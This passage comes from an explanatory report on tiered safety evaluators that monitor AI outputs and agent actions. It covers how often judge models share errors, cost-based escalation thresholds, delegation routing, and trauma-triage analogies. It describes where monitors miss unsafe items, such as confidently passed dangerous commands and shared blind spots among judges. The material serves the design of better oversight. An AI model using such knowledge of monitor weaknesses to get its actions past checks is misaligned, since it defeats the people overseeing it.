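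Judgments about agents often fit this description, since the judge has to compare what a command would do with what the user authorised. Anthropic's reasoning tier removed most false alarms on agent actions, but it never reviews the actions that the first tier allows, so its results don't show whether reasoning would also reduce misses.

### When both tiers make the same mistake

A second tier can be accurate overall and still be of little use, if it fails on the same items as the first.

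*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, reports that LLM judges repeated 96% of a fast model's most confident wrong answers. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 errors by the fast model, Jev, choosing the 12 most confident from each of seven collections of essays, dialogues and written answers, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch would have expected 50.3% if the judges had erred independently. More reasoning didn't help, since the share was 97.2% at high reasoning effort. Using each company's more expensive model lowered it only to 94.8%.

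The 96% may not hold for safety judgments. The sample is small, and none of the seven collections tests safety. Most of the judgments were ratings on a scale, such as for an essay's grammar, and the judges tended to rate lower than people did. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with one another.

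A closer comparison is HealthBench, where the judge decides whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second fast model on it, Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges repeated 44.4% of Decider's most confident errors, well above the 24.8% expected by chance, but disagreed with it on the rest, so escalation could have fixed many of those. However, the LLM judges again repeated most of Jev's confident errors on HealthBench.

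To measure shared errors on safety data, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave three AI judges 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 71% accuracy. The average correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they erred on exactly the same items.

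This correlation shows how much a second judge could fix. If two judges have the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ, the second is wrong on the following share of the first one's errors:

e + ρ(1 − e) = 0.29 + 0.60 × 0.71 ≈ 0.72

The second judge would therefore correct about 28% of the first one's errors, while an independent judge of the same accuracy would correct 71%. The second judge would also introduce as many new errors as it corrected, because the two are equally accurate. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A majority vote of the three judges was right on only 68% of the pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that, on a task unrelated to safety, nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

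Some of this overlap may come from faulty labels, since a label that three strong judges all disagree with may be wrong. Difficulty seems to explain little of the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for a group of smaller judges, the average correlation among six frontier judges, including three Gemini models, fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety pairs.

Tiered evaluators usually pair a small model with a large one, and such pairs share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight judges (models that anyone can download), which averaged 65% on the safety pairs, compared with 68% for the six frontier judges. The published averages imply an error correlation of about 0.16 between a small judge and a frontier judge. At that correlation, a frontier judge would correct nearly 60% of a small judge's errors.

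This doesn't justify escalating everything. Over 1,000 such pairs, the frontier judge would fix about 200 errors and introduce about 170 new ones, so the result depends heavily on which items the evaluator escalates. The 60% figure also covers all errors, and the share is probably lower for the confident errors that a gate keeps.

### Predicting the benefit of escalation

Escalation benefit is the expected fall in error cost from sending an item to the next tier, excluding the cost of running that tier. It can be negative because the next tier can overturn a correct verdict.

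The invented evaluator passed 645 items as safe on a fast exit, but 12 of them were unsafe. Suppose the second tier would catch 9 of those 12 misses but also wrongly flag 30 of the 633 safe items. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit of escalating all 645 items, measured in false alarms, is 9 − 30 = −21, so escalation does more harm than good. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the net benefit is 9 × 20 − 30 = 150.

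A confidence gate uses the first tier's uncertainty as a proxy for this benefit. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the benefit directly in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*.

1. A safety probe scores every input. The probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. On labelled development examples, a larger "expert" model also gives a score. Pona and colleagues define the delegation value of an example as P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label). A positive value means that the expert's score is closer to the truth.
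3. They train a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations, since nobody knows the correct label of a live input.
4. They choose a threshold for this prediction on separate examples. A statistical test keeps the share of escalated inputs within a set budget, with 90% confidence.
5. In use, an input goes to the expert if its predicted value is above the threshold, and the expert's score replaces the probe's.

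Pona and colleagues tested this on conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and tool use. When up to 35% of inputs could go to a 27-billion-parameter expert, the method was 2.8 points more accurate than sending the expert the most uncertain inputs. With an expert that was worse than the probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points. With this weaker expert, the method stopped escalating at around 35% of inputs even when the budget allowed 80%, while the uncertainty rule escalated the full 80%.

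A confidence gate can miss errors that a probe makes confidently. In one example, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The safety probe confidently mislabelled the conversation, so the uncertainty rule ranked it 100th of 128 for escalation and did not escalate it. The second probe sent it to the expert, which labelled it correctly.

Predicting the benefit also changed which subjects got more scrutiny. With the larger expert and a 20% budget, the method escalated 31.8% of the online-harm conversations, compared with 11.4% under the uncertainty rule. For tool use, it escalated 7.5%, compared with 35.3% under the uncertainty rule. So a router that predicts benefit can give more attention to harmful material, although RACER's goal of overall accuracy may favor giving it less.

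These results are limited evidence about misses. The labels record whether a conversation is high-stakes, not whether it is harmful, and the scores measure accuracy and ranking, not sensitivity. The second probe's predictions also correlated only weakly with the true values (a rank correlation of 0.33 for the larger expert). It learned from labelled examples in the same four domains as the test, while the safety probe learned only from synthetic data. Some of the improvement may come from those extra labels, which an operator could also have used to retrain the safety probe.

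Delegation value weights misses and false alarms equally, so it approximates escalation benefit only at an error-cost ratio of 1. For unsafe training examples, an operator could multiply their delegation values by a higher ratio, which would make the second probe favour inputs where the expert is likely to catch a miss.

### Which kinds of extra scrutiny have support

The evidence best supports using a different model as the second tier, provided its errors overlap little with the first tier's. Operators can check this before deployment by running both models on known unsafe items and counting how many of the first tier's confident misses the second catches. A small classifier followed by a frontier model is a more promising pair than two frontier models, even if those two come from different companies.

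A rubric produced the largest gain on safety, but the evidence comes from small models and rubrics tailored to the test. Using a rubric also doesn't require a second tier. If it adds only a quarter to the cost of a judgment, a capable language model in the first tier can use it on every item, leaving fewer misses for a second tier to catch. A small classifier like LeanGuard can't use a rubric, so it would have to learn the policy from its training labels.

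Longer reasoning by the same model has the weakest support on ordinary moderation benchmarks. It may help more with agent actions and complicated policies, but testing this requires counting misses among the actions the first tier allowed.

None of these experiments used a person as the second tier. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through, but a trained reviewer who sees a few escalated cases a day and has time to investigate each might do much better.

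## Deriving an escalation threshold from the costs of error

The confidence required for a first tier's verdict to stand depends on the cost of each kind of error and on the second tier's accuracy and running cost. These quantities are enough to calculate the thresholds between passing, escalating and blocking an item.

### One tier

Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe, Cm the cost of a miss and Cf the cost of a false alarm. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the item has an expected cost of pCm, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cf. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)Cf < pCm, which rearranges to

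p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

The threshold depends only on the error-cost ratio, Cm/Cf. At a ratio of 1, the evaluator should block an item that is more than 50% likely to be unsafe. The threshold falls to 9.1% at a ratio of 10 and to 1% at a ratio of 100.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. Elkan points out that the best decision may be to treat an item as unsafe even though it is probably safe. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if fraud is more than about 40% likely,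 but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if fraud is more than about 4% likely.

Elkan recommends training the classifier without changing the mix of training examples, then applying the costs to its probabilities. An operator can therefore use one guard model with different thresholds for different actions, such as deleting a database and overwriting a scratch file.

A classifier may also decline to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for this "reject option" in pattern recognition. In the cost-based version, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) explains it, the system abstains when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. If either error costs C and abstaining costs k, a system with confidence c should abstain when (1 − c)C > k, or

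c < 1 − k/C

This is a confidence gate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that can ask a person to decide. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure that the action is right.

So a confidence gate is the best possible rule when both errors cost the same and whoever receives the escalated item settles it at a fixed cost without making mistakes. Neither condition holds for most safety judgments.

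### Adding a second tier

Now suppose that the evaluator can escalate to a second tier, which costs k to run and has sensitivity s and specificity t. Its verdict is final. Assume for now that its errors are independent of the first tier's given the truth. This means that it catches the same share of unsafe items, and clears the same share of safe ones, whatever score the first tier gave them. The three options have these expected costs:

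- Pass: pCm
- Block: (1 − p)Cf
- Escalate: k + p(1 − s)Cm + (1 − p)(1 − t)Cf

The cost of escalating is the price of the second tier, plus the misses and false alarms that the second tier makes itself.

Escalating is cheaper than passing when k + p(1 − s)Cm + (1 − p)(1 − t)Cf < pCm. Collecting the terms in p gives k + (1 − t)Cf < p[sCm + (1 − t)Cf], and so the lower limit is

p > (k + (1 − t)Cf) / (sCm + (1 − t)Cf)

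Escalating is cheaper than blocking when the same cost is below (1 − p)Cf. This simplifies to k + p(1 − s)Cm < (1 − p)tCf, and so the upper limit is

p < (tCf − k) / (tCf + (1 − s)Cm)

The evaluator should pass items below the lower limit, escalate those between the limits and block those above the upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the evaluator should never escalate, and the one-tier rule applies.

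Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that match the two above. Treating a patient corresponds to blocking. Cf corresponds to the harm of treating a healthy patient, and Cm corresponds to the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated.

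*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a medical test is useful only if its result could change the decision. The limits can be read the same way. If the second tier were free, an "unsafe" verdict on an item at the lower limit would raise its probability of being unsafe exactly to the one-tier threshold. For any item below that limit, even an "unsafe" verdict wouldn't justify blocking.

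### A worked example

This example measures costs in units of one false alarm, so Cf = 1. It assumes that the second tier costs k = 0.02 per judgment, catches 90% of unsafe items (s = 0.9) and clears 95% of safe ones (t = 0.95). If a judgment costs 1.2 cents, as Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra, a false alarm would cost about 60 cents. The table gives the limits for three costs of a miss.

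| Cost of a miss | One-tier threshold | Lower limit | Upper limit | Confidence needed to accept "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.4% | 89% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.77% | 48% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.08% | 8.5% | 99.9% |

As the cost of a miss rises, the whole escalation range moves down. The evaluator escalates more of the first tier's "safe" verdicts, because catching a miss now avoids a larger cost. It also blocks more suspicious items without escalating them, because the second tier wrongly clears one unsafe item in ten. At a miss cost of 100, escalating an item that is certainly unsafe would therefore cost as much, on average, as 10 false alarms. If the second tier never made mistakes, the upper limit would stay at 98% in all three rows and only the lower limit would move.

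The first tier rated the earlier force-push safe with 97% confidence, so p = 0.03, and the gate at 0.9 passed it. If a miss costs 10, however, the expected cost is 0.30 for passing the command, 0.97 for blocking it and about 0.10 for escalating it, so the evaluator should escalate. The gate also passed the overwriting of a scratch file with the same score. If a miss there costs only 1, the expected cost is 0.03 for passing the action and about 0.07 for escalating it, so the evaluator should let it through.

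The branch deletion had a "safe" score of 0.82, so p = 0.18. The evaluator should escalate the command if a miss costs 1 or 10. If a miss costs 100, blocking has an expected cost of 0.82 and escalating has one of 1.86, so the evaluator should block the command without escalating it, even though the first tier rated it probably safe.

Tuberculosis care provides an example of the same shift with a real test. De Rooij and colleagues review a study that asked clinicians how they would manage invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient without a test once the probability of disease reached 79.6%. For an unstable patient with tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 3.4%. In the terms used here, the error-cost ratio rose from about 0.26 to 28. The study then calculated that a standard molecular test is worth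 doing when the probability of disease is between 8.2% and 97% for the stable patient, and between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable one.

The formulas also limit the benefit of escalation. It is largest for an item exactly at the one-tier threshold, where it equals (s + t − 1) × CfCm/(Cf + Cm). In the example, this is 0.43 when a miss costs 1, 0.77 when it costs 10 and 0.84 when it costs 100. However costly a miss becomes, the benefit never reaches the cost of one false alarm, because the evaluator can always block the item instead. An expensive human review therefore makes sense only if wrongly blocking an item is expensive too, or if blocking isn't possible.

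### Why a symmetric gate falls short

A confidence gate at 0.9 escalates every item with p between 10% and 90%. When both errors cost 1, this is close to the best range of 7.4% to 89%. When a miss costs 100, the best range is 0.08% to 8.5%, so the gate passes every item in that range and escalates only items that it should block.

Raising the threshold widens the range in both directions. The next table shows the effect on 1,000 invented items with accurate probabilities when a miss costs 10. Each cell gives the action and the group's total expected cost, including the cost of running the second tier.

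| Items | p | Gate at 0.9 | Gate at 0.99 | Two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.2% | Pass, 16.0 | Pass, 16.0 | Pass, 16.0 |
| 100 | 3% | Pass, 30.0 | Escalate, 9.9 | Escalate, 9.9 |
| 50 | 20% | Escalate, 13.0 | Escalate, 13.0 | Escalate, 13.0 |
| 30 | 70% | Escalate, 22.1 | Escalate, 22.1 | Block, 9.0 |
| 20 | 97% | Block, 0.6 | Escalate, 19.8 | Block, 0.6 |
| Total | | 81.7 | 80.7 | 48.5 |

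The stricter gate escalates 200 items instead of 80 but barely reduces the total cost. Checking the items at 3% lowers the cost by about 20, but giving the second tier a chance to release the items at 97% raises it by about 19. The two-limit rule escalates 150 items, and its total cost is about 40% lower than either gate's. The size of this reduction depends on the invented mix, but no single threshold could produce the results in the third column.

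A confidence gate also prioritizes the wrong items for review. It favors items near 50%, where the first tier is least sure. When a miss costs 10, the evaluator should simply block these items, and escalation is most beneficial for items near 9%.

Part of the stricter gate's loss comes from letting the second verdict replace the first. If the first tier gives an item a 97% chance of being unsafe and the second calls it safe, the combined probability that it is unsafe is still about 77%, assuming the two tiers' errors are independent. An evaluator that combined the verdicts would still block the item. In the example, combining them would cut the cost of the gate at 0.99 from 80.7 to about 49.5. A developer who wants to keep a symmetric gate could recover most of the loss this way, but much of the second tier's work couldn't change the outcome.

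Medicine has also used a symmetric gate. Böttcher and Felder recount that in 2013 the European Society of Cardiology recommended non-invasive tests for stable coronary artery disease when the probability of disease was between 15% and 85%. The tests had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, and the society reasoned that testing outside this range would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning treats both errors as equally bad and ignores the cost of testing. If a missed case were ten times as bad as needless treatment, the range for a free test with the same accuracy would be 1.7% to 36%.

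### A weaker second tier

The example assumes a good second tier. The reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues trained catches 46% of unsafe items at a 5% false-alarm rate. With that sensitivity and a miss cost of 10, the escalation range shrinks from 0.77%–48% to 1.5%–15%. At a sensitivity of 10%, the range is 6.7%–9.3%. At a sensitivity of 5%, it disappears, and the second tier's verdict carries no information because it flags unsafe items no more often than safe ones. A weak second tier narrows the range from both sides, so the evaluator should pass more of the apparently safe items and block more of the suspicious ones.

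Independence between the two tiers matters most at the lower limit. If they share blind spots, the second tier's overall sensitivity overstates the share of the first tier's misses that it will catch there. Take an item with p = 1% and a miss cost of 10. If the second tier catches 90% of such misses, escalation has a benefit of about 0.04, twice its cost. If it catches only 28%, roughly the share of errors that one frontier judge would correct for another in the data of Hossain and colleagues, the benefit is −0.02, because the new false alarms outweigh the misses caught. Escalation would then be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 25 times as much as a false alarm.

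The formulas still work when errors overlap, as long as s and t describe the second tier's performance on items with the first-tier score in question. For the lower limit, those are items the first tier rated very probably safe.

The second tier's specificity matters most near the lower limit, because most items there are safe and it has to avoid false alarms on them. In the example, false alarms account for 0.05 of the 0.07 in the numerator of the lower limit, and the cost of the second tier accounts for the other 0.02. At a miss cost of 10, making the second tier free would lower the limit from 0.77% to 0.55%, while making its specificity perfect would lower it to 0.22%. Sensitivity matters more for suspicious items, where the second tier mainly has to avoid releasing something unsafe. If its sensitivity were 95% and its specificity 90%, the range would shift upward, to 1.3%–63%.

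An operator might therefore want a highly specific judge to check "safe" verdicts and a highly sensitive one to check "unsafe" verdicts. Böttcher and Felder found a similar pattern in tests for prostate cancer when the benefit of treatment was about 2.85 times the harm of treating a healthy patient. For men with a 12% to 27% probability of disease, the best plan was to treat only if two tests were both positive. From 27% to 44%, the best plan was to rely on a single sensitive test, and from 44% to 63%, it was to treat if either of two tests was positive.

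### Small probabilities

When misses are very costly, applying the lower limit requires estimating very small probabilities, which classifiers do poorly. At a miss cost of 100, the evaluator has to distinguish an item with a 0.05% chance of being unsafe from one with a 0.1% chance. Only about one in 1,300 items right at the limit is unsafe, so checking the estimate takes many thousands of labelled examples. A later section discusses this problem.

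*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models on 10 benchmarks and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy (the "expected calibration error") of 6% to 28% before any correction. Standard corrections, fitted to labelled data, reduced the gap to below 2.5% in most cases. That was enough for an evaluator with a 2-billion-parameter first tier and an 8-billion-parameter second tier to come within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. But 2.5 percentage points is more than three times the lower limit at a miss cost of 10, and about thirty times the limit at 100. An average over all scores can also hide a serious error among the lowest ones.

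A small error in a score can change the decision near the lower limit, though an error of the same size at 70% would not. If a score of 0.5% should be 2%, an evaluator with a miss cost of 10 will pass the item at an expected cost of 0.20, when escalating would have cost 0.09.

The proportion of unsafe items in the training data is another source of error. Developers often train and test guards on data with many unsafe examples, while real traffic contains few. Elkan gives a correction for this, which assumes that unsafe items and safe items each look the same in both settings and only their proportions differ. In terms of odds, it is

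live odds = model's odds × (odds of unsafe in live traffic / odds of unsafe in training)

Suppose half of the training items were unsafe but only one in 1,000 live items is. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to a live probability of about 0.9%. At a miss cost of 10, the evaluator would block the item based on the uncorrected score, but the corrected probability falls just inside the escalation range.

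Some classifiers rank items well but give scores that are too close to 0 or 1. Elkan noted this in naive Bayes, a simple older method, and advised choosing the threshold by experiment instead of assuming the scores are accurate. For a guard model, an operator could try many pairs of limits on labelled items and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. This requires only that higher scores mean higher risk. It doesn't help when a model gives nearly all items the same extreme score, as the reasoning guard described earlier did.

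Some agents decide when to escalate, and they don't reliably apply a sensible threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and labelling toxic comments. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case, then asked it to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, GPT-5-nano switched at 91%, and two other models mostly escalated at every accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the switching point.

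Stating the costs helped some models. When told that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 76% of the time, up from 65%, and 87% of the time when it also reasoned more. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model barely improved until it could reason, when its score rose from 62% to 79%. Training that model to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up a figure and scored about 84%. Ordinary code can do this simple arithmetic, so the model only has to supply a good probability.

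DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Their formula assigns the same cost to every error, so it can't account for a difference in cost between a miss and a false alarm.

### A fixed budget

If an operator has a fixed number of reviews to allocate instead of a price per review, the best policy is to rank items by escalation benefit and escalate from the top until the reviews run out. The benefit of the last item escalated then serves as the price k, and the two limits apply as before.

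In the example with a miss cost of 10, suppose reviews are so scarce that an item gets one only if the benefit is at least 0.4. Setting k = 0.4 narrows the escalation range from 0.77%–48% to 5.0%–28%. The evaluator would then pass an item at 3% and block one at 40%, although it would have escalated both with a larger review budget.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, ICML 2026) derives the general version of this rule for cascades, which use tiers of language models to answer questions rather than to judge. Bouchard calls the implied price a shadow price. At the best thresholds, an extra dollar buys the same gain in quality at every point where the system could escalate, because otherwise moving money to a point with a higher gain would improve the result.

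The same principle applies when safety items share a budget with other work. Suppose the first tier has a 40% chance of being wrong on a math comparison, the second tier has a 10% chance, and an error costs as much as one false alarm. Escalating the comparison then has a benefit of 0.30. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, escalating a safety item at 3% has a benefit of 0.22, so the math comparison should go first. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the safety item's benefit is 0.49 and it should go first. If a miss costs no more than any other error, as in the router that Zhang and colleagues built, the safety item's benefit is slightly negative.

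### Choosing a tier before the first one runs

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, math and programming. The best two-model cascades reached 90% of the top quality at 56% to 80% lower cost than the most accurate single model on four benchmarks, and at 15% lower cost on the fifth, a set of hard factual questions. Running every item through a longer fixed chain of models did worse on all five. Even with a choice of which models to include, allowing more than two didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 percentage points.

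Bouchard found that a simple router beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks. The router used a numerical summary of the question to predict which models would answer correctly, then sent the question to one of them before any model had run. The margins were small, roughly 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and the two were practically tied on the math benchmark. On the fifth benchmark, TriviaQA, the router was about 3 points worse because its summary of the question predicted correctness no better than chance.

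On three of the four benchmarks where the router won, its predictions were less accurate than the cascade's confidence scores. It still won because a cascade always incurs the cost of running the first model, even on questions it then escalates. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, combined the two approaches and got consistently better results than with either alone, provided that the system could estimate answer quality well.

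The saving would be smaller in many safety evaluators. At the prices Li and colleagues measured, JEV costs about 0.4% as much per judgment as GPT-6 Astra, so skipping it on escalated items would save almost nothing. Skipping the first tier would save more where that tier is itself a large model, or where delay matters. Bouchard's benchmarks include no safety judgments and weight all errors equally. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train the tiers and the router together, but its theory also assigns every wrong answer the same loss of one unit.

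Routing in advance is also useful when misses are harmful, because a router can send an action to the second tier based on what the action could do, without waiting for the first tier's score. An operator who knows that the first tier is often confidently wrong about force-pushes could send every force-push straight to a stronger judge. This would cost more than applying the lower limit to well-calibrated scores, but it would still escalate a dangerous command that the first tier had scored at 0.01%.

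## Error rates that trauma triage accepts

Trauma services send some patients to the top tier because of what happened to them, whatever their first measurements show. Hospitals that follow the American College of Surgeons' standards call the full trauma team for a gunshot wound to the chest even if the patient's blood pressure is normal. Trauma care also has separate targets for two triage errors: under-triage, which gives a severely injured patient too low a level of care, and over-triage, which gives a patient more care than the injury needs.

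### Who summons the trauma team

Ambulance crews and hospitals decide which hospital an injured patient goes to (field triage) and whether a trauma team is waiting on arrival (trauma team activation). According to *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway*, field triage criteria date from 1976 and cover abnormal vital signs, particular injuries, how the injury happened, and special circumstances such as age or medication. Scandinavian hospitals later adopted the same criteria, almost unchanged, for activating their teams.

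Who makes the triage decision varies from place to place. In Germany the ambulance service activates the team, guided by national criteria that it can override. In the northern French Alps an emergency physician at the scene grades each patient A, B or C by seriousness. American trauma centres write their own criteria for each level of response, but the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) lists eight criteria that must trigger the highest level, one of which is the emergency physician's discretion. The others include systolic blood pressure below 90 in an adult, a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, and a score below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (unresponsive) to 15 (fully alert).

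For the highest level of activation, a trauma surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival at a Level I or II centre, at least 80% of the time. Level III centres, which treat mild to moderate injuries and transfer the rest, have 30 minutes. Each hospital sets its own response time for a partial activation. Other patients first see an emergency physician, who can ask for a surgical consultation. A patient who needs the full team and doesn't get it therefore still receives care, but the right surgeon may arrive late.

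### The severity score and the matrix

Nobody at the roadside knows exactly how badly a patient is hurt, so hospitals check triage decisions afterwards. Most use the Injury Severity Score. Trained coders rate each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), take the highest rating in each of the three worst-injured body regions, and add the squares of those ratings. A patient with ratings of 3, 3 and 1 scores 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A score of 16 or more usually counts as severe injury, so a single injury rated 4 is enough.

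The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sorts patients into a matrix.

| Response | Not severely injured | Severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | A | B | C |
| Partial team | D | E | F |
| No team | G | H | I |

The over-triage rate, A/C, is the share of full activations that were unnecessary, which equals one minus the positive predictive value. The under-triage rate, (E + H)/(F + I), is the share of patients without a full team who turned out to be severely injured.

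Many researchers instead calculate under-triage as (E + H)/(B + E + H), the share of severely injured patients who didn't get the full team (1 − sensitivity). Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, prefer this version because the matrix's denominator includes people with minor injuries, who can't be under-triaged.

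### The College's targets

The 2014 edition sets a goal of under-triage below 5% because delayed treatment can cause avoidable death or disability, while over-triage does the patient little medical harm and mainly adds cost and work for the larger centres. This argument is qualitative, and the edition doesn't derive the 5% from it. Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues (2018), in *The magic number*, complain of "limited rationale for this figure".

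The passage that sets this goal gives no number for over-triage. According to the trauma surgeon Morgan Schellenberg, in *Trauma Team Activation*, the College defines no acceptable level but suggests that 25% to 35% is typical. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that the College's 2006 recommendations allowed 30% to 50% over-triage and put the under-triage limit at 5% to 10%. Düsing and colleagues still cite a 50% ceiling for over-triage. Brune, Bittner and colleagues (2025), in *Traumateamaktivierung nach Verkehrsunfällen*, treat 50% as tolerable and 25% to 35% as the aim.

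The current edition, which the College last revised in July 2025, requires hospitals to monitor both rates, but its standards on team activation and performance review set no limit for either. The College tells hospitals to use only this edition, so the 5% goal from 2014 no longer applies. The College may not have changed its mind about under-triage, because it cut the number of standards from 387 to 110 in the same revision. Norway's trauma registry still recommends under-triage below 5%, while the Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*.

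### What the targets mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured patients are severely injured. If 5% under-triage means that the full team misses 5% of those 100, it treats the other 95. If 35% over-triage means that 35% of activations are needless, those 95 patients account for the remaining 65%. The hospital then activates the team about 146 times (95/0.65), including about 51 times needlessly. Those 51 patients are only 5.7% of the 900 who didn't need the team, even though the over-triage rate is 35%.

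The result is very different if 5% refers to the College's matrix.

| | 5% of severely injured patients | 5% of patients without a full team |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured, full team | 95 | 54 |
| Severely injured, no full team | 5 | 46 |
| Needless full activations | 51 | 29 |
| Over-triage, as a share of activations | 35% | 35% |
| Over-triage, as a share of the 900 others | 5.7% | 3.2% |

In the second column, the hospital misses almost half of its severely injured patients but reports a miss rate of 5%, because it divides the 46 misses by the 917 patients who had no full team. It could lower that rate without identifying any more severely injured patients by recording more people with minor injuries.

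The first column is a very demanding standard, requiring a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94.3%. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a study in which the American field triage criteria had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 68.7%. Applied to the 1,000 patients, those criteria would miss 14 of the severely injured and select 282 of the others, for an over-triage rate of about 77%.

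### Why the error counts don't give a cost ratio

The first column has about ten needless activations for each missed patient. This ratio depends on how well the criteria separate the two groups of patients as well as on how bad the College considers each error, so it doesn't show that the College considers a miss ten times as bad as a needless activation. The American field criteria would produce about 20 needless activations per miss, even if nobody's view of how bad each error is had changed. Perfect criteria would produce no errors of either kind, however bad the errors were considered.

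The error-cost ratio depends instead on what a small change in the criteria would gain and lose. Suppose that catching one more severely injured patient would take 40 more needless activations, while accepting one more miss would avoid 25. A service that deliberately keeps its current criteria must consider a miss as bad as 25 to 40 needless activations. On a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of less injured patients who get the full team, the slope at the chosen point represents this trade-off. The ratio equals the odds against severe injury, here 9 to 1, divided by that slope.

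The study of alarm criteria mentioned above estimated two such trade-offs at a Swiss trauma centre. Activating the team at a coma score below 9, instead of below 14, would have avoided 28 needless activations and missed 9 additional severely injured patients, or about 3 needless activations avoided per extra miss. Dropping the crash-mechanism criterion for people in cars and trucks would have avoided 257 and missed 8 additional patients, or about 32 per extra miss. The first estimate is rough because the study gives inconsistent percentages for that change. Even so, a service that considers one miss as bad as ten needless activations should keep the coma criterion as it is and drop the crash criterion, although both changes cause nearly the same number of misses.

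Germany's national guideline dropped most of its crash-mechanism criteria in 2023. Brune and colleagues compared road-accident patients at a hospital in Essen in the year before and the year after. Activations fell from 257 to 157. They counted an activation as needless if the patient didn't then go to intensive care, and these fell from 192 to 114. Patients who went to intensive care without an activation rose from one to three. The change avoided about 39 needless activations per extra miss, close to the Swiss estimate, but two extra misses could easily be chance. Brune and colleagues describe under-triage as clearly below the 5% limit because the three patients were only 0.5% of those without an activation, but they were 6.5% of the 46 patients who went to intensive care.

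A ratio from trauma care can't be used directly in the formulas for AI evaluators either. Over-triage is a needless escalation that the specialists who examine the patient can correct within minutes. Its cost is closer to *k*, the cost of running the second tier, than to the cost of wrongly blocking a safe request.

### What hospitals achieve

Actual undertriage rates are far above the 5% goal. In *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients*, Dunham, Huang and colleagues (2024) pooled seven studies that reported the share of severely injured patients who did not get a full team activation. The rates ranged from 15.3% to 84.6%, with a pooled rate of 52.2%.

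The next table shows how much the denominator matters in real data. The Swedish figures come from *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden*, the Ohio figures from Dunham and colleagues' hospital, and the German and Swiss figures from Düsing and colleagues. The last percentage for Germany and Switzerland was calculated from Düsing and colleagues' published counts.

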